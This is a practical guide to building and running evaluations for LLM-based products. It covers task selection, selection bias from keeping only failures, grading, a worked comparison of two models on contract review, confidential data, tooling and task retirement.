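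People who have no outputs yet can use a model to generate inputs, but simply asking it for test questions tends to produce repetitive ones. Husain instead lists the ways requests can differ. For Rechat, which makes an assistant for estate agents, he listed four features (such as property search), four situations (such as no matching homes) and four kinds of client (such as an investor). That gives 64 combinations, and a model can write a request for each. Someone still has to check that a request for the "no matching homes" situation finds no homes in the test database. Husain advises against generating the answers too, since they would contain the model's own mistakes. You also can't tell from invented requests how common a failure is among real users.

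### Yang's rule of adding only failures

Yang collects tasks while he programs, and considers only those that a leading model failed on the first attempt. They are easy enough that he expected the model to succeed, but hard enough to be a useful test.

One of his tasks involves recordings of a terminal, the window in which programmers type commands. He wanted to turn a recording into a series of plain-text frames, but the only program he could find, agg, makes animated GIFs. He gave a model agg's source code and asked for a version that writes text instead. The hard part is deciding when the screen has changed enough to count as a new frame, and the model's program didn't decide this exactly as agg does. When Yang explained how agg groups changes into frames, the model got it right. He thinks he shouldn't have to explain this, so he left it out of the task.

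The task is fair because the model can find the rule in the source code. Yang says he could make it harder by removing the code from the prompt. The model would then have to remember or guess agg's rule, and the test should accept other sensible ways of choosing frames.

A failed job also provides most of the grader. Yang already has a wrong program and a reason to think it's wrong, so he turns that reason into a test. He then tries other models and prompts until he gets a program that passes, which helps him find faults in the test and gives him the working program he originally wanted.

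This works well for short programs. For changes to existing projects, Yang proposes two other kinds of task:

- A codebase task stores the version of the project from just before the request. To test a new model, he restores that version and lets the model make the change. The files have to specify the exact versions of any other software the project needs, or it may not run later.
- A transcript task stores only the conversation up to the point where the model made its mistake, and tests what comes next. If a model keeps adding code that hides error messages, for example, a simple program can check whether the next reply does so too.

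Transcript tasks take fewer resources because nothing has to run, but they are better for comparing prompts than for comparing models. The saved conversation contains one model's earlier decisions, and another model might never have reached that point. Transcript tasks also require a coding tool that shows the full prompt it sends to the model, which rules out many commercial tools.

Chance alone can bias the rule against the model that failed. Suppose two equally good models each have a 50% chance of passing each of 60 tasks. Someone runs the first model once and keeps the 30 tasks it failed, so its recorded score is 0 out of 30. The second model then passes about 15 of the 30 and looks far better, but the first model would also pass about 15 if it tried again.

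The same thing can happen when you change a prompt. Yang started his suite partly to find out whether his prompt changes had any effect. A change with no effect would appear to fix about 15 of these 30 tasks.

The owner of such a suite should therefore rerun the old model or prompt alongside the new one. This is enough if the failures are random, but not if they are consistent. Suppose instead that each model has a fixed set of 30 tasks it always passes, out of 60, and always fails the rest, and that the two models' failures are unrelated. On the 30 tasks the first model failed, it still scores 0 on a rerun, and the second still scores about 15.

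Adding the 30 tasks that the first model passed corrects this. The first model then scores 30 out of 60, and the second scores about 15 on each half, for a total of about 30. To make a smaller suite, the owner can keep the same fraction of the failures as of the successes, as the contract company did. Yang's method leaves out most of these ordinary successes because he usually asks for complete programs only when he expects a model to manage them. His suite is good for finding what a new model has learned to do, but a fair comparison also needs some ordinary requests.

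### Grading and running the tasks

Code can grade most of the contract company's tasks, and running it on the known good and bad answers is a quick way to test it. *How many examples do I need for an eval?* (Husain and Shankar, 2026) says that a simple code check may need only a few examples of each kind.

An LLM judge takes much more preparation. One recommendation is to calibrate it on 100 to 200 labelled answers for each kind of failure. At ten minutes per answer, that takes the lawyer 17 to 33 hours, compared with less than seven for grading all 40 answers by hand. A judge therefore saves no time until the company has tested about three to five models or prompts. The lawyer should save the verdicts from those first rounds, which can later serve as labels. Whoever grades by hand should also shuffle the answers and hide the models' names.

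Three trials per task are a reasonable start, since they show which results vary between attempts. With two models and 40 tasks, that makes 240 attempts. At 20 cents each, they would cost $48, probably less than an hour of the lawyer's time. At $3 per attempt, a coding agent would cost $720, so its owner might run every task once and repeat only some. Yang expected a run of his suite to cost a few dollars.

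### Choosing between two models on 40 tasks

After five months, the company considers a newer model. It runs both models once on the 40 tasks:

| | Current model passes | Current model fails |
|---|---|---|
| New model passes | 23 | 8 |
| New model fails | 3 | 6 |

The current model passes 26 tasks and the new one passes 31. Their results differ on 11 tasks, 8 that only the new model passes and 3 that only the current model passes. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 23% of the time, by the same paired comparison as before.

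A researcher wouldn't publish this as proof that the new model is better, but the company has to use one of the two. The 23% isn't the probability that the new model is worse. If the company had considered every possible split of the disagreements equally likely beforehand, the result would make it about 93% likely that the new model is better. That assumption gives too much weight to large differences, which are uncommon between two good models, but the evidence still favours the new model. If switching were free and all mistakes were equally bad, the company should switch.

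The price difference matters less when volume is low. Suppose the new model costs $3 per contract and the current one $1. For 120 contracts a year, the new model costs $240 more. If the gap of 5 tasks in 40 is real, the company gets about 15 more correct reports a year, at $16 for each additional one. With the same price difference per conversation, a shop with 10,000 support conversations a month would pay $240,000 more a year, so it should run a larger test first.

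The company's mistakes aren't equally bad, so the lawyer reads the 11 cases:

| | False alarm | Missed notice period | Missed liability cap | Grading error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model's 8 failures | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| New model's 3 failures | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

In one case, the code rejected a correct quotation because of a line break. With that corrected, the score is 31 to 27 and the disagreements split 7 to 3. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 34% of the time.

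More importantly, most of the new model's advantage comes from raising fewer false alarms. It raised four fewer in 40 contracts, or about 12 fewer a year, which saves the lawyer an hour at five minutes each. Each model missed two clauses that the other found, but a missed liability cap could cost far more than a missed notice period. On this evidence, the model with the lower score may be the better choice.

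Two missed caps could be bad luck, so the company runs both models five more times on each of those two contracts. It ignores the first attempts because they were the reason for choosing these contracts. If the new model misses the cap in nine of ten attempts and the current model finds it every time, the company should keep the current model. It could also tell the new model to check every schedule for a cap, then test that model on the cases the company set aside and on new contracts. If both models miss the cap in about three of ten attempts, the difference on the first run was probably luck. The company could then switch to get fewer false alarms, but the lawyer should keep reading the liability clauses whichever model it uses.

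It is better to decide in advance which mistakes would rule out a model, because someone who wants the new model can easily excuse two missed caps afterwards. *AI Evals* suggests reporting separate scores for failures that should block a release and failures that users can tolerate. A missed cap would count in the first score and a false alarm in the second.

### Work that isn't programming

In many jobs, a model's answers can be checked against facts even when there are no tests to run. Dave Guarino has been building an eval for questions about SNAP, the US food assistance programme, where small details of the eligibility rules decide whether someone gets help. Willison noted in 2025 that evals for such specific fields were still rare. These tasks should include the date and the place, because a correct answer can become wrong when the rules change.

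For a summary or a report, the owner can list the facts it has to contain. If a model turns meeting notes into a summary, the checks might be whether each of five decisions appears, whether each has the right person's name next to it, and whether the summary includes a sixth that nobody made. Finding four of the five decisions is a clearer result than a rating of 4 out of 5 for accuracy. *AI Evals* recommends such yes-or-no checks over a 1-to-5 rating because people disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4.

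Sometimes it helps to change the product so that people can check its output more easily. *AI Evals* gives the example of an AI system that writes a medical report from a patient's records. A doctor who sees only the finished report has to search the records to check it. If the system first shows the facts it has extracted, each linked to its source, the doctor can correct them one by one. Those corrections can also become test cases.

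Style is harder to test. An example eval in *smevals* (Willison, 2026) prompts models to write haikus and checks that each reply has exactly three non-empty lines. This catches replies that ignore the format, but a terrible poem would still pass. To judge tone or humour, the eval's owner can compare two models' answers side by side, with the names hidden, and choose the better one.

For conversations, *AI Evals* recommends "N−1 testing". If a real conversation went wrong at the sixth message, the model gets the first five and writes the sixth. This is usually more realistic than having another model play the customer, but it can't show how the rest of the conversation would have gone. If a one-line question produces the same mistake, the test can use that question instead of the conversation.

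### Confidential data

The contract company's lawyer is allowed to read all of its contracts, but testing a new model also sends 40 of them to that model's provider. Using another company's LLM judge or a hosted evaluation tool would send copies to those providers too. The company should check its agreements with suppliers and with each provider before the first run.

When the person writing the evals isn't allowed to see the data, *AI Evals* suggests four options, in order of preference:

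1. Ask for permission to use some real cases, for example from customers who agree to share them.
2. Have people who already have access check the outputs as part of their normal work.
3. Remove or change the confidential parts.
4. Invent cases.

Redaction tools miss things, so someone has to check their output. Redaction can also change the task. Replacing a supplier's name is usually harmless, but changing a liability cap from three months' fees to fifteen would make a conflicting clause acceptable. The company should run the current model several times on both the original and edited versions. If the results differ consistently, the edit has probably changed the difficulty.

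### Tools and running costs

A spreadsheet is enough for the first 50 outputs. For repeated runs, several open-source tools can save time:

| Tool | Suitable for |
|---|---|
| smevals | Small suites that compare models, prompts or scaffolds |
| Promptfoo | Tests that run whenever a program or prompt changes |
| vitals | People who work in R |
| Harbor | Agents that need a clean computer environment for every trial |
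| Langfuse | Teams that have to keep records on their own servers |

In smevals, an eval is a folder of text files. Willison recommends having a coding agent read the tool's instructions and write the files. The tool stores the models' answers separately from the grades, so a user who fixes a grader, such as the one that rejected a quotation because of a line break, can regrade the old answers without paying for new ones.

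Tasks should be in plain files that don't depend on one company's service. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) told users that it was winding down its hosted Evals product. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, existing evals became read-only on 31 October, and the company scheduled the final shutdown for 30 November. OpenAI recommended Promptfoo, and its guide explains how to recreate each eval there by hand. The guide warns users to check any recreated grader, especially an LLM judge, before relying on it. OpenAI is buying Promptfoo but has promised to continue the open-source project.

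How often to run an eval depends on what it costs, whether models still fail it, and how bad a failure would be. *AI Evals* gives examples like these:

| Check | Recent results | Harm from a failure | How often to run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code checks that a contact was saved correctly | All pass | Medium | After every change |
| A cheap judge checks whether a support agent solved the problem | Some pass | Medium | Every night |
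| An expensive judge rates the quality of answers | All pass | Medium | Every two weeks, or never |
| An expensive judge checks whether a legal assistant reveals secrets | All pass | High | Before every release |

These schedules suit a product that changes every day. The contract company needs to run its tasks only when it changes the model, the prompt or the list of required terms.

### Adding and retiring tasks

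Teams with a product in use typically read at least 100 new records every two to four weeks, according to *AI Evals*. The contract company has only ten new reports a month, so its lawyer can read all of them and add any new kind of failure to the suite.

A task should be removed if its answer is out of date and not worth correcting, or if nobody does that kind of work any more. If every model has passed it for months, the decision depends on what the task costs to run and how serious the harm it guards against is. A check for a missing liability cap can stay as a regression test because it costs a few cents and a failure would be serious. An expensive judge that checks for a minor style fault should be removed.

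Scores from before and after such changes aren't comparable, so the company should number each version of the suite and rerun the current model whenever the tasks change.

It can also be worth keeping a few tasks that no model passes yet. Anthropic recommends writing evals for abilities that a team hopes to have in a few months. Husain and Shankar generally advise against writing evals before seeing real failures, because nobody can predict all the ways a model will fail, but they make an exception when the requirement is already clear. According to the conference site AI Engineer, Goyal's company, Braintrust, had an eval for a feature idea, but a score of around 10% was too low for a release. The company reran the eval on each new model until Claude Sonnet 4 did well enough, and shipped the first version of the feature two weeks after that model came out.
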